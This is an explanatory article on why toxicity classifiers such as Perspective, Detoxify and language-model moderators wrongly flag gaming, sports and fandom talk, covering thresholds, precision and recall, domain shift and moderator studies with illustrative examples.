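# Why toxicity classifiers wrongly flag gaming, sports and fandom language

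## What a toxicity classifier does and what counts as a false positive

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores or labels a text by how likely readers are to find it abusive. News sites, forums and game platforms run these programs on their comments because people write far more than moderators can read. The programs sometimes miss abuse (a false negative) and sometimes flag harmless text (a false positive). Communities built around games, sports and television shows are prone to false positives because their members often praise, tease and retell plots in words that would sound hostile elsewhere.

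One Reddit comment about college football complained that Oregon "turns into charred duck everytime they get close to a natty". Oregon's teams are called the Ducks and a natty is a national championship, so the joke is that the team falls apart whenever a title is in reach. In *Needling Through the Threads*, Liu, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) include the comment, paraphrased to protect the writer, among examples from their tests of Needle, a tool they built for Reddit moderators. Voters had pushed its score down to minus 10, so some readers disliked it, but it criticizes a football team and threatens nobody.

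### From score to action

Needle sends the text of each comment to Perspective, a free scoring service owned by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective gave the duck joke 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which a text counts as flagged, and Needle's default was 0.2. The joke scored higher than that, so Needle highlights it in the thread and a moderator decides whether it stays.

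Two more comments from the same study show how much the choice of threshold matters. A remark about the safety sensor in a table saw scored 0.01, and a reply that called another user a jackass scored 0.66. At a threshold of 0.2, Needle flags both the joke and the insult. At 0.5 it would flag only the insult, which is what most moderators would presumably want, and at 0.7 it would flag neither. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that users of Perspective generally set the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7, so one common setting would flag the insult and another would miss it. It is easy to find a threshold that works for three comments, but among thousands, the scores of harmless and abusive texts overlap and no threshold separates them cleanly.

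Each site decides what happens to a flagged comment. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes several ways sites use Perspective. Disqus, a commenting service, shows the result to moderators as a tag. The Spanish newspaper El País warns commenters about their wording before they post. Other sites sort the review queue by score, or publish comments below a threshold without review. Some remove comments based on the score. By default, the plugin described in Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* rejects any comment that scores above 0.8.

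Under guidance for Perspective's users, reproduced on the site modsys, how a site uses the scores depends on its staffing. A site with few moderators might publish every comment scoring below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large publisher could read every comment and spend the most time on those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is least certain. Rieder and Skop report that Jigsaw advises against letting the model decide alone, because such models "will always make some mistakes".

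The harm from a false positive therefore depends on what happens to the flagged comment. A needless highlight wastes a few seconds of a moderator's time. A needless hold can keep a comment about a live match hidden until the match is over, and a needless removal gives a fan the impression that ordinary fan talk is against the rules.

### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

The simplest moderation tool is a word list. Reddit's built-in AutoModerator applies rules that moderators write, many of which are triggered by a keyword. A word list is fast, and a moderator can see exactly which word triggered it, but it matches only spelling. In March 2025 a moderator of the forum r/popculture saw AutoModerator flag a post about the video game Luigi's Mansion 3, with an instruction to "check for violence", because the post contained the word "Luigi" (The Verge, *A Reddit moderation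 tool is flagging ‘Luigi’ as potentially violent content*). Nintendo's character shares a first name with Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare. A Reddit spokesperson denied that any sitewide filter for the name existed, but users still began putting the words "nothing violent" in front of their Nintendo memes (WBUR, *Why Reddit users are prefacing memes featuring Nintendo's Luigi with 'Nothing Violent'*, 2025).

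To build a trained classifier, a developer collects many comments, has people label them as toxic or not, and fits a model that links patterns of wording to the labels. The model can then score sentences that nobody has written before, and it returns a graded number, whereas a keyword rule gives a yes or no. Perspective, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service for developers are all trained classifiers. Detoxify is an open model that anyone can download, and OpenAI's service sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. A community that uses one of these classifiers also adopts the developer's idea of what is abusive.

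A large language model (LLM), the kind of text model behind chatbots, can take its definition from the community instead. A moderator writes out in ordinary words what to judge and by which rules, for instance that users may mock a team but not another user. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, language models built for this work, accept a written policy along with the text. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever writes the policy then chooses the definition.

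Communities use these tools together, so an error in one can cause errors in another. A sports moderator who tried Needle told Liu and colleagues that if the toxicity graph spiked, the team would find out what people were discussing and add related words to AutoModerator. If the spike came from fan talk that the classifier had wrongly flagged, the new keyword rule would repeat the mistake.

### Perspective and its score

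Rieder and Skop trace Jigsaw's Perspective project to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign centred on video games. Jigsaw also took encouragement from the game League of Legends, where 92% of players reportedly changed their behaviour after automated warnings about sexist or abusive remarks.

Perspective API launched in 2017. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive people out of the discussion. Separate scores cover insults, threats, profanity, sexually explicit text, attacks on identity and "severe toxicity", but most users look only at the main toxicity score. Perspective scores each text without the conversation around it.

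At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and by the end it worked in 18 languages. Hartmann and colleagues list the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb among the companies that built it into their comment systems, and Nogara and colleagues add Reddit, El País and the gaming platform Faceit. A Faceit director said in a Jigsaw press release that the company had used Perspective's model as the baseline for its own anti-toxicity engine. Hartmann and colleagues also found 241 papers that use or study Perspective.

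Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will stay in service until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone toxicity scorer. Perspective's errors will still be relevant after it closes, because Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions and carries over the same notion of toxicity. Detoxify's documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent. Researchers can also continue to study Perspective itself using the scores that Hartmann and colleagues have published for 5.9 million snippets of text.

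Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a Detoxify user on GitHub, gives "You are an idiot" an example score of 0.8 and explains that 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. On that reading, the score measures how widely readers agree that a comment is toxic, not how severe it is. A mild jibe that nearly everyone finds rude can therefore score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

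Even the official reading is too generous, because of a step that Hartmann and colleagues found in Jigsaw's technical documentation. Jigsaw normalises the scores against a set of comments of which half are toxic and half are not. No real forum looks like that. Suppose the normalisation works perfectly, so that of every 100 comments in the balanced set that score 0.7, 70 are toxic and 30 are harmless. Now take a forum where 5% of comments are abusive. There the harmless comments outnumber the abusive ones by 19 to 1, where in the balanced set the ratio was 1 to 1. For every 70 abusive comments that score 0.7, the forum will have about 30 × 19 = 570 harmless ones with the same score. Only 70 in 640 of the comments at 0.7 are abusive, or about 11%. (This assumes that the forum's harmless comments score like the harmless ones in Jigsaw's set. For a gaming forum that is probably optimistic.)

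The same score can mean different things in different languages and at different times. When Nogara and colleagues machine-translated German tweets about Covid-19 vaccines into English, the median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the model without keeping old versions available. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers ran a well-known collection of test prompts through a later version of the service, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. A threshold that suited a community one year could therefore be wrong for it the next, even if its members talked the same way.

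### Counting the errors

Once a threshold is set, every text falls into one of four groups. The invented counts below describe a week in a game forum with 10,000 comments, 200 of them abusive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abusive** | 160 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 200 |
| **Harmless** | 490 (false positives) | 9,310 (true negatives) | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

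The share of all comments that are abusive is the prevalence, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Three other measures describe how the classifier performs:

- **Recall** is the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags: 160 ÷ 200 = 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of all harmless texts that it flags: 490 ÷ 9,800 = 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that really are abusive: 160 ÷ 650, or about 25%.

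About 75% of the flags here are wrong, a share equal to one minus precision. A moderator working through the queue therefore sees about three harmless comments for every abusive one, even though the classifier flags only 5% of harmless comments. That 5% is the false positive rate, which is closer to what an ordinary member experiences because it is the chance that a harmless comment of theirs gets flagged.

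Papers on moderation often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. In the forum above, one paper could report a false positive rate of 5% and another 75% for the same tool in the same week. Readers can tell which measure a paper uses by checking the denominator, which is all harmless texts for the true false positive rate and all flagged texts for the false discovery rate (one minus precision).

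Precision also depends on what share of a community's comments are abusive, even when the classifier's recall and false positive rate stay the same. In a rougher forum, where 1,000 of the 10,000 comments are abusive, a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would produce 800 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, for a precision of 64%. A vendor's precision figure from one site is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

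Overall accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier sorts correctly, is misleading here. The invented classifier gets 94.7% of comments right, but a program that never flagged anything would get 98% right.

### Who decides that a flag is wrong

To fill in the table, someone must first have sorted the 10,000 comments into abusive and harmless. The person labeling the duck joke could be its writer, an Oregon fan, a forum moderator, or a paid worker who sees the sentence without the thread and may never have heard of the Ducks. Perspective's main model was trained on labels from paid workers of this kind. Liu and colleagues observe that a score of 0.7 may signal a problem in one community and be normal in another. That leaves the community to decide what counts as abusive, but its members also disagree with each other.

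*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million Reddit moderation log entries up to November 2022, from 24 forums, most of them political or otherwise contentious. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same item. When a bot acted first in such a dispute and a human acted last, 93.46% of the time the bot had removed something and a human then restored it. This is good evidence that moderators often correct their bots, but it doesn't show how often the bots are wrong, because it leaves out removals that nobody contested, including mistaken ones that nobody noticed.

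More than half of the actions in disputed cases were in disputes that involved no bot. In one example from Alipour and colleagues, AutoModerator removed a comment because of a word filter, a human moderator restored it, and a second human moderator removed it again. The researchers treat the last action as correct, so they count the filter as right. If the second moderator had not acted, they would have counted the same removal as a false positive.

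## The kinds of language that moderators report as misread

Six of the ten Reddit moderators who tried Needle told Liu and colleagues that the way their communities talk complicates automatic toxicity detection. These moderators know their forums well and could see Perspective's scores for recent comments, so their complaints are a good starting point for identifying what classifiers misread.

### How the moderators tested Needle

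Liu and colleagues recruited ten US-based moderators of large, active forums. Three moderated forums about games, two about sports, two about anime and one about television shows. The other two moderated an academic forum and a DIY forum. The forums had between about 400,000 and 5.9 million members, and the moderators had 6.5 years of experience on average.

Each session lasted about an hour and used two days of comments from the moderator's own forum, which the researchers had downloaded beforehand. The moderator first looked for a discussion that might need attention, then went through its comments and decided which to remove or report. Removing a comment in Needle changed nothing on Reddit. Afterward, the moderator answered interview questions.

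Needle's overview page had a histogram of toxicity scores across the whole forum. A coloured bar beside each post showed how many of its comments scored above a threshold, and Needle highlighted those comments inside the discussion. Moderators could move the threshold, and the display updated to match.

The researchers logged an average of 270.8 changes to the toxicity threshold per session, compared with 35.6 to a similar threshold for votes. That is more than four changes a minute for an hour, so the log probably counted each small movement of the control. The first task also encouraged experimenting, since every moderator kept changing the threshold or the sort order until the charts showed a post with some toxic comments. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the default of 0.2 was wrong. Better evidence comes from one of the game moderators, who said they had to keep adjusting the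 threshold to find the right sensitivity for the community.

Eight of the ten moderators found the toxicity features on the overview page useful, and eight liked the highlighting and filtering inside discussions. The academic forum's moderator pointed out that Reddit's own review queue sometimes misses toxic comments because nobody has reported them. An anime moderator would treat the score as a "second opinion" when unsure whether to remove something.

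Eight moderators found the overview's toxicity features useful and six complained about community language, so at least four must have done both. One of them, a game moderator, thought Needle worked "a little bit more intelligently" than Reddit's tools, but also warned that a game's fictional setting affects what counts as toxic. These moderators still found a classifier that misreads some fan talk worth having, at least as a highlighter that leaves the decision to them.

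### What the game, sports and television moderators reported

A second game moderator said that phrases a classifier treats as toxic can be praise in gaming culture. One of the sports moderators said comments were misclassified because people talk emotionally about sports. The television moderator, like the game moderator who had praised Needle, brought up jargon and fictional context. A comment may use a show's own vocabulary or describe something that happened to a character.

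Besides an adjustable threshold, the other sports moderator wanted a model that understands niche vocabulary and cultural nuance and takes account of what the community removes. Until then, they would set a high threshold and look for discussions with an abnormal number of toxic comments. That might help distinguish a real fight from ordinary match talk on a forum where such talk scores fairly high.

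Liu and colleagues identify five of the six moderators who complained, and all five run game, sports or television forums. This is only weak evidence that these communities have a particular problem, because eight of the ten participants came from game, sports, television or anime forums. The two moderators from other kinds of forum are too few for a comparison.

The paper summarizes each complaint in a clause and quotes almost none of the phrases involved. It says that praise can look toxic in a game forum, for example, but doesn't give the wording or the toxicity score. It is also unclear whether the moderators were describing comments that Needle had just highlighted or drawing on years of experience with other filters.

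The joke about Oregon turning into charred duck is the only piece of fan talk that the paper prints with a score. That score, 0.39, is above Needle's default threshold of 0.2, but it belongs to a paraphrase of the joke. Liu and colleagues ran the paraphrase through Perspective and checked that its score stayed within 0.2 of the original's. The fan's own words could therefore have scored anywhere from 0.19 to 0.59, and at the very bottom of that range Needle would not have highlighted them. The researchers print the joke to illustrate a score of 0.39, and they do not call that score a mistake.

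The study also did not measure an error rate, because the moderators did not judge every highlighted comment, or a random sample of them, and record how many were harmless. They saw Needle for about an hour, on saved comments, without the pressure of a live match or a new episode. The study shows that experienced moderators recognise the problem and can describe its sources, but the share of wrong flags in a football forum, for example, could be 5% or 50%.

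### Violent verbs for play

The moderators' complaints, together with cases from outside the study, suggest six kinds of misread language, and one comment can belong to several. Examples credited to a source or to a particular community are documented. The rest are invented to show wording that seems at risk of a false positive, and none has been tested on a classifier.

Many games are about fighting, so players often sound violent when they describe ordinary play. In a team battle game, "Kill the healer first, then burn the tank" is advice to attack the character who restores the other team's health before the one built to absorb damage. Sports fans use violent verbs too. When they say "We're going to slaughter them on Saturday", they mean that they expect their team to win by a lot.

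In at least one documented case, automated moderation wrongly flagged the word "exterminate" in a game community on the chat service Discord.

Comments addressed to another member are harder to interpret. "I'll kill you next round" is worded like a threat, with a speaker, a victim and a time, but an insider reads it as a boast because "next round" refers to the game. Without those two words, the insider would have to know that the two people were playing each other, which the comment alone may not reveal.

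### Insults and profanity as praise

The documented source for this kind of language is the game moderator who described "toxic" phrases as praise but gave no example. A possible example is "That shot was disgusting, you absolute freak", posted under a clip of a difficult shot. Players would take it as a compliment meaning roughly that no normal person could have made that shot. Basketball fans might call a dribble "filthy" because it left a defender facing the wrong way, and "he's a fucking monster" can mean that a player dominated the game.

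In all three comments, the rude word shows how impressed the writer is, and a milder word would make the compliment weaker. People also use profanity this way, so a model like Detoxify that treats all swearing as toxic has difficulty with this kind of language.

Insiders get much of the meaning of a word like "disgusting" from what it refers to. In the first example, it describes a good shot. But "you're disgusting" could express admiration after a brilliant play or contempt after an argument. Members who have watched the clip know which is meant, but the clip cannot affect Perspective's score.

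### Anger at a result rather than a person

Sports fans often post within minutes of something going wrong. "This defence makes me want to throw my television out of the window" is an invented example of a familiar complaint, which other fans understand to mean that the writer's team keeps conceding. "Burn this club to the ground and start again" is a demand for new owners, a new coach or new players, and nobody in the forum would take it literally. Gamers make similar complaints, such as "I hate this stupid game, see you all tomorrow", which usually means that the writer lost and will play again.

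The duck joke is the closest documented example. It is more mocking than angry, but it is also about a team's record in big games.

This kind of language tends to come in bursts. The sports moderator who complained about emotional talk also told the researchers that the toxicity graph would be useful as an alarm, since a rising line would show when to step in. But after a lost final, hundreds of fans might curse the result within a few minutes. The line could then rise even if nobody had been abused, and the moderator would still have to open the discussion to check.

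Anger at a result can also be hard to separate from an attack on a person. Most fans would read "The referee belongs in prison" as an exaggerated complaint about a bad decision, but the referee is a real person, and so is the player who missed the penalty. A moderator might leave up comments about a scoreline, however angry, and still want to review those that name somebody.

### Mock insults among members

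In some communities, members insult each other as a form of play. The best documented example here is the "read", a drag queen's witty, cutting remark about another performer. In *Reading is Fundamental*, Heiner studies reads on the reality television contest RuPaul's Drag Race and compares such ritual insults to the "Yo Mama" jokes schoolchildren tell. These insults are a performance and unlikely to do much harm.

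Linguists call this mock impoliteness, meaning remarks that would be rude in another setting but that the people involved take as friendly. *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness* draws on drag queens' backstage talk and on interviews. It finds that insiders value reads partly for "building a thick skin" against hostility from both outsiders and other LGBT people.

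Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers found that the tweets contained conventionally offensive words that had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech, which Perspective did not detect.

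The comparison with white nationalists mixes two possible errors. Perspective may have scored the drag queens too high, and it may also have scored the white nationalists too low, because a person can argue for racist policies in polite sentences. Liu and colleagues also warn that automated filters can overlook harassment in polite wording. A ranking of accounts is not enough to separate the two errors or to determine how many harmless tweets a site would have flagged at a given threshold. The close reading of tweets is better evidence about false positives because it is based on what the words meant.

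The study may also apply less well to a fan forum because it dates from 2021, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years. The tweets were public posts by well-known performers, who may write differently from forum members chatting among themselves. Still, a Drag Race fan forum would probably contain a lot of the same language, in quotations from the show and in members' own attempts at reads.

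Gamers and sports fans trade mock insults too. In an invented example, one player writes to another, "You're garbage and I hope your controller breaks. Same time tomorrow?" Other players would read this as two friends arranging their next game, because the second sentence shows that they get along. Plenty of banter includes no such clue, and then the only evidence that the insult is friendly is the two members' history together and how the target replies.

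A mock insult also depends on the target accepting it as a joke. A newcomer who receives the same message from a stranger may reasonably take it as abuse, even if regulars say that everybody talks like this.

### Names and plot events from fiction

People who discuss stories mention what happens in them, and much of it is violent. "I'm so glad she finally poisoned him" could be a viewer welcoming a plot twist. "Who should I kill at the end of chapter two?" could come from a player stuck on a choice in a game. Other fans automatically understand that the victim is fictional. Similarly, in discussions of otome games, in which the player courts fictional characters, an angry comment about a man who lied may be about a character.

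Fandom vocabulary can also be misread when fans use it to express strong feeling. In "I would die for this ship", the writer is saying how much they like a "ship", a romantic pairing of two characters. Even a character's name can look offensive. Batman's first sidekick is Dick Grayson, so a comment praising "Dick" may be about him.

Reddit flagged the Luigi's Mansion 3 post over a fictional character's name, although the trouble with the name began with a real person. A Reddit spokesperson told The Verge that extra automatic checks had switched on because r/popculture, a forum with more than 125,000 members, had recently dropped to a single moderator. One check looked for keywords that "could — but don't necessarily — indicate violating content". The remaining moderator told The Verge that Reddit, not the forum's own team, had put "Luigi" on the list.

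Those two accounts are compatible, because Reddit could have had no sitewide filter for the name, as its spokesperson said, and still have given one forum a keyword list that included it. The spokesperson added that the extra checks were temporary and that moderators could still approve flagged posts. By that account, the mistake gave a moderator a brief extra review and did not lead to any bans.

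WBUR described a conspiracy theory on Reddit that the company was using aggressive tools to hide posts supporting Luigi Mangione. In the same week as the flag, Reddit had also announced that it would warn people who repeatedly upvoted banned content, starting with violent content. Users may have put "nothing violent" on their Nintendo memes as a precaution, a protest or a joke, so the number of such memes doesn't show how many posts Reddit flagged.

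The forum r/FreeLuigi, where people discuss the case against Mangione, already required its members to refer to him by his initials. A filter for "Luigi" would miss posts that followed this rule but still catch posts about Nintendo.

The flag came from a keyword list, so it is not evidence of how a trained classifier would treat the same post, but it illustrates how quickly a harmless name can become risky. Nintendo fans had been writing about Luigi for decades and had not changed how they talked. A killing in December 2024 gave the name a second meaning, and by March a filter was flagging it as a possible sign of violence.

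### Technical terms that look like slurs or threats

Some alarming words are the official names of things. In baseball, a suicide squeeze is a play in which the runner on third base sprints for home as the pitcher throws, trusting the batter to bunt the ball. A rugby team has a player called the hooker, who uses a foot to win the ball in the scrum. In the shooting game Counter-Strike, one side plays the terrorists, so "terrorists should plant the bomb at B" is ordinary tactical advice. These examples are illustrations, but errors of this kind have been documented. Hate speech classifiers have flagged comments about chess, in which the two sides are called black and white and attack each other.

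Technical language isn't always misread. The comment about a table saw's safety sensor scored only 0.01. The risk seems to come from terms that have a hostile meaning outside the hobby.

A fan who gets a warning for "slaughter" can write "beat" instead and lose only some vividness, but other misread terms often have no convenient substitute. Rugby fans have no other ordinary name for the position of "hooker", so a site that asks them for different wording is in effect asking them to stop discussing it. The word can still be an insult when one member of the same forum applies it to another, and a moderator who exempts it everywhere will let those insults through.

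## How a classifier comes to misread community language

When a classifier flags a rugby comment containing "hooker", a moderator can see which word looks suspicious but not why it led to the flag. The word may raise the score wherever it appears. The training text may have used it differently, or the people who labelled that text may not have known rugby. The comment may also make sense only alongside something the classifier never received, such as the rest of the thread. Each cause has its own test, and one flag can have several causes. Testing whether the word raises the score wherever it appears takes only the scoring tool and a few minutes, so it makes sense to start there. Most of the other tests need community members to label comments.

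### Word cues

The comment "He's a monster, he killed them in the fourth quarter" praises a basketball player for dominating the end of a game. A very simple classifier might add a weight for each word to a fixed value called the bias, then convert the sum, z, into a toxicity score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). In this invented model, the bias is −3.0, "killed" has a weight of +2.2, "monster" has +1.6, and the other words have no weight. The sum is −3.0 + 2.2 + 1.6 = 0.8, which gives a score of 0.69.

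Now suppose the developer adds sports comments to the training data. Most comments that mention a fourth quarter are harmless, so the phrase gets a weight of −2.5, and the praise's score drops to 0.15.

| Weighted words in the comment | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| monster | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| killed | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| killed, monster | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| killed, monster, fourth quarter | −1.7 | 0.15 |

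This repair also lowers the scores of abusive comments, because the new weight applies to every comment about a fourth quarter. If "idiot" has a weight of +3.5, the score for "You idiot, did you even watch the fourth quarter?" falls from 0.62 to 0.12. The model needs an interaction, which is a negative weight that applies only when "killed" and "fourth quarter" occur together. The praise would then score 0.15 and the insult would stay at 0.62.

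Most current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that represent each word partly through the words around it. A transformer can therefore treat "killed" in a sentence about basketball differently from "killed" in a sentence about a burglary, but it learns to do so only if that reduces its errors in training. If nearly all the training comments containing "killed" are threats or arguments about murder, a model that relies on the word alone makes few mistakes, so training does little to change it. Transformers are usually trained first on large amounts of general text, including sports reports, so the model may already distinguish the two uses. It still has to learn from labelled comments that the sporting use is harmless.

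Scoring two edited versions of a flagged comment can show whether a classifier is reacting to certain words and ignoring their context. If the comment is "He's a monster, he killed them in the fourth quarter," the first edit replaces the suspicious words with bland ones: "He's a star, he beat them in the fourth quarter." A large drop means the original words were causing the high score. The second edit keeps those words and changes the setting: "He's a monster, he killed them in the car park." If this version scores about the same as the original, the model isn't using the sports context. Repeating the edits on a few dozen comments that contain the same word makes the test more reliable, since a single comment can be atypical.

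In *RECAST*, Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) had 50 people try Recast, a tool that showed a classifier's toxicity score as they edited a comment, marked the words that seemed to matter most and suggested replacements. The classifier was a transformer trained on Wikipedia discussion comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions. One participant tried two sentences of their own. An affectionate one beginning "I love this motherfucker, I'd take a bullet for him" scored 100%, while "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" scored 2%.

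That participant was looking for failures, and a single pair of sentences cannot show how common they are. In a more systematic second experiment in the same study, the classifier still flagged 9.9% of the comments that people had edited without Recast, but only 2.4% of those edited with it. But human raters generally found the comments edited with Recast more toxic than those edited without it. People using Recast had learned to remove the words that the classifier reacted to, but the hostility often remained.

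Those results are from 2021, and larger models have since become better at this. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025) tested two OpenAI models on 100 chat messages from the battle game Dota 2, without giving them examples or game rules. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-3.5 flagged 16 of the 68 harmless messages and the newer GPT-4 flagged 6. GPT-3.5's errors included game terms, nicknames and complaints about how somebody was playing. The sample is small and both models are now old, but the newer one did better, as one would expect.

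Newer models still respond to word cues, some of them hard to guess. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already labeled. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. The corresponding figures for a single human rater, checked against the other raters, were 6% and 10%.

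Haiku probably rates comments full of "you" as more toxic mainly because of the word itself, though these comments may also be a little more hostile in ways the human raters missed. Replies deep in a thread contain more "you", so Haiku's labels made threads look more toxic the deeper they went, while the human labels showed a slight decline. When Yue rewrote "you" in the third person and changed nothing else, two thirds of that false rise disappeared. Friendly banter is mostly addressed to somebody, so a fan forum that replaces Perspective with a language model should include "you" in its edits.

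### Domain shift: vocabulary, prevalence and meaning

If the edits show that a word drives the score, the next place to look is the text on which the classifier learned that word. Domain shift can mean three different changes, and each needs a different repair:

- **Vocabulary:** the community writes different kinds of text, but any given text means the same as before.
- **Prevalence:** abuse is more or less common, but abusive and harmless texts each look the same as before.
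- **Meaning:** the same text has a different chance of being abusive.

If x is the text and y is its label, these are changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y | x). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls them covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, but *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for a change in meaning, so it is safer to check a paper's definitions than to rely on its terms. A fan community usually differs from the training text in all three ways.

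#### Vocabulary

Much of the public training data for toxicity classifiers consists of comments on news sites and Wikipedia. One version of Detoxify, for example, was trained on Civil Comments, a large collection of news comments. In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) compared part of that collection with chat from three games.

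| Source of text | Average words per comment or chat line | Share labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (news) | 54.6 | 8% |
| For Honor | 4.0 | 21% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 3.2 | 32% |
| Dota 2 | 2.4 | 24% |

A news comment of 55 words usually contains something that reveals its topic. A chat line of three words may contain one alarming verb and nothing to offset it. Slang and abbreviations make this worse, as Jia (2026), in *In-game Toxic Detection*, points out, because a general model may not recognise the few remaining words. In the toy model, that would be like knowing the weight of "killed" but having none for "fourth quarter". (Posts on a Reddit forum can be as long as news comments, so the difference in length matters mainly for live chat.)

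Yang and colleagues ran Perspective on all four sets with a threshold of 0.7. Its precision was 84% on the news comments and 73% to 75% on For Honor and Rainbow Six Siege. The drop in precision understates how much more often Perspective flagged harmless messages in the games, because the game chat contained far more abuse. The published figures can be used to estimate that Perspective flagged about 1% of the harmless news comments and 4% of the harmless lines in each of those two games. These estimates are rough, partly because the researchers dropped the roughly 13% of chat lines that produced a language error in Perspective.

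Missed abuse was the larger problem. Perspective's recall fell from 61% on news comments to 38% on For Honor and 24% on Rainbow Six Siege. Some of the drop reflects spam, which Perspective was not built to detect and which made up more than a third of the toxic lines from Rainbow Six Siege. Unfamiliar vocabulary probably still causes misses, because the model cannot have learned that a word is toxic if the word never appeared in its training data.

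On Dota 2 chat, Perspective's precision was 11%, below the 24% that picking lines at random would have given, and its recall was 1%. The researchers blame slang and very short lines, but the most common words in the lines labelled openly toxic include ordinary swear words, which Perspective normally flags. A fault in the test seems at least as likely an explanation as an extreme domain shift.

One test is to list the few hundred words that community members use most and count how often each appears in a public training set such as Civil Comments. The classifier has little basis for scoring words that rarely appear there. Comparing the average comment length in the two sources takes no extra work.

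#### Prevalence

A classifier also learns how common abuse is in its training data. The toy model's bias reflects this rate, so it should be lower for a forum with less abuse. Suppose the toy model learned from news comments, of which 8% were toxic, and now scores comments on a game forum where 2% are. If nothing else differs, the odds that a comment is abusive should be multiplied by (0.02 ÷ 0.98) / (0.08 ÷ 0.92), or about 0.23. This lowers the bias from −3.0 to about −4.45, and the score for the praise of the basketball player drops from 0.69 to 0.34.

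Every comment's odds of being toxic fall by the same factor, so the comments stay in the same order. Moving the threshold can therefore correct for a change in prevalence if nothing else has changed.

The shares in the table are not a reliable guide to prevalence in those games, because the researchers deliberately chose more Rainbow Six Siege and For Honor matches that had a lot of chat or a reported player. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) used a language model to classify more than 20 million messages and found that both the amount and the type of toxicity varied by game. Some of that variation could come from the model misreading one game's slang more than another's.

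The mood of a single community can also change within hours. Hill (2025), in *Catching Stray Balls*, scored the mood of 62 million posts from 41 Reddit forums for football clubs, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). During matches, the average was −0.25 when the club went on to lose and +0.07 when it won. Posts that a toxicity model flagged were also much more negative than the average post. The mood and toxicity scores both came from automated models, which may have been reacting to the same angry words, so the results don't prove that fans abuse each other more after a defeat. But they do mean that a sample from a quiet week could be misleading.

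Having members label a random sample of comments, not just flagged ones, tests whether abuse is as common in their community as in the training data. A sports forum should sample comments from wins, defeats and days without a match.

#### Meaning

In Dota 2, players type "ez", short for "easy", to tell their opponents that beating them took no effort. For *CONDA*, Weld, Huang and colleagues (2021) had annotators label about 45,000 chat messages from the game, and "ez" appeared 1,932 times in the messages labelled implicitly toxic. An outsider might see only a remark about difficulty. Conversely, the labelling guidelines give "kill the fucking helicopter" as an example of a harmless message because, despite its violent verb and swear word, it isn't aimed at another player.

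Changing the threshold cannot fix this. If a classifier scores the harmless helicopter message above the sneer "ez", any threshold low enough to flag "ez" also flags the helicopter message. The model has to learn the community's meanings or be given them along with the text.

To test how much training on other sites helps, Weld and colleagues trained copies of one model on tweets, on posts from a white supremacist forum and on comments from Fox News, and tested each on the Dota 2 messages. Accuracy was between 81% and 83%, which they describe as generally good. But only 19.7% of the messages were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right about 80% of the time.

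One way to test a suspicious word is to collect about 50 comments that contain it, have community members label them, and compare the share that are abusive with the same share in the public training data. If 60% of comments containing "filthy" are abusive in the training data and 5% are abusive in a basketball forum (both invented figures), the word's meaning has changed.

Finding candidate words is the harder part, since members may not notice their own slang. *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to find them automatically. The method trains a language model further on the community's posts, then compares the numbers that represent each word before and after. The words whose representations changed most are probably the ones the community uses in its own way. The method needs no labels, but it doesn't show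 whether the local meaning is friendlier or more hostile, so "filthy" and "ez" could both appear on the list.

### Labels from outside the community

A classifier trained on plenty of sports or gaming text can still misread it, because it learns to reproduce the labels annotators gave that text. If annotators who don't follow basketball mark "he killed them" as toxic, more examples labeled the same way will only make the error more consistent.

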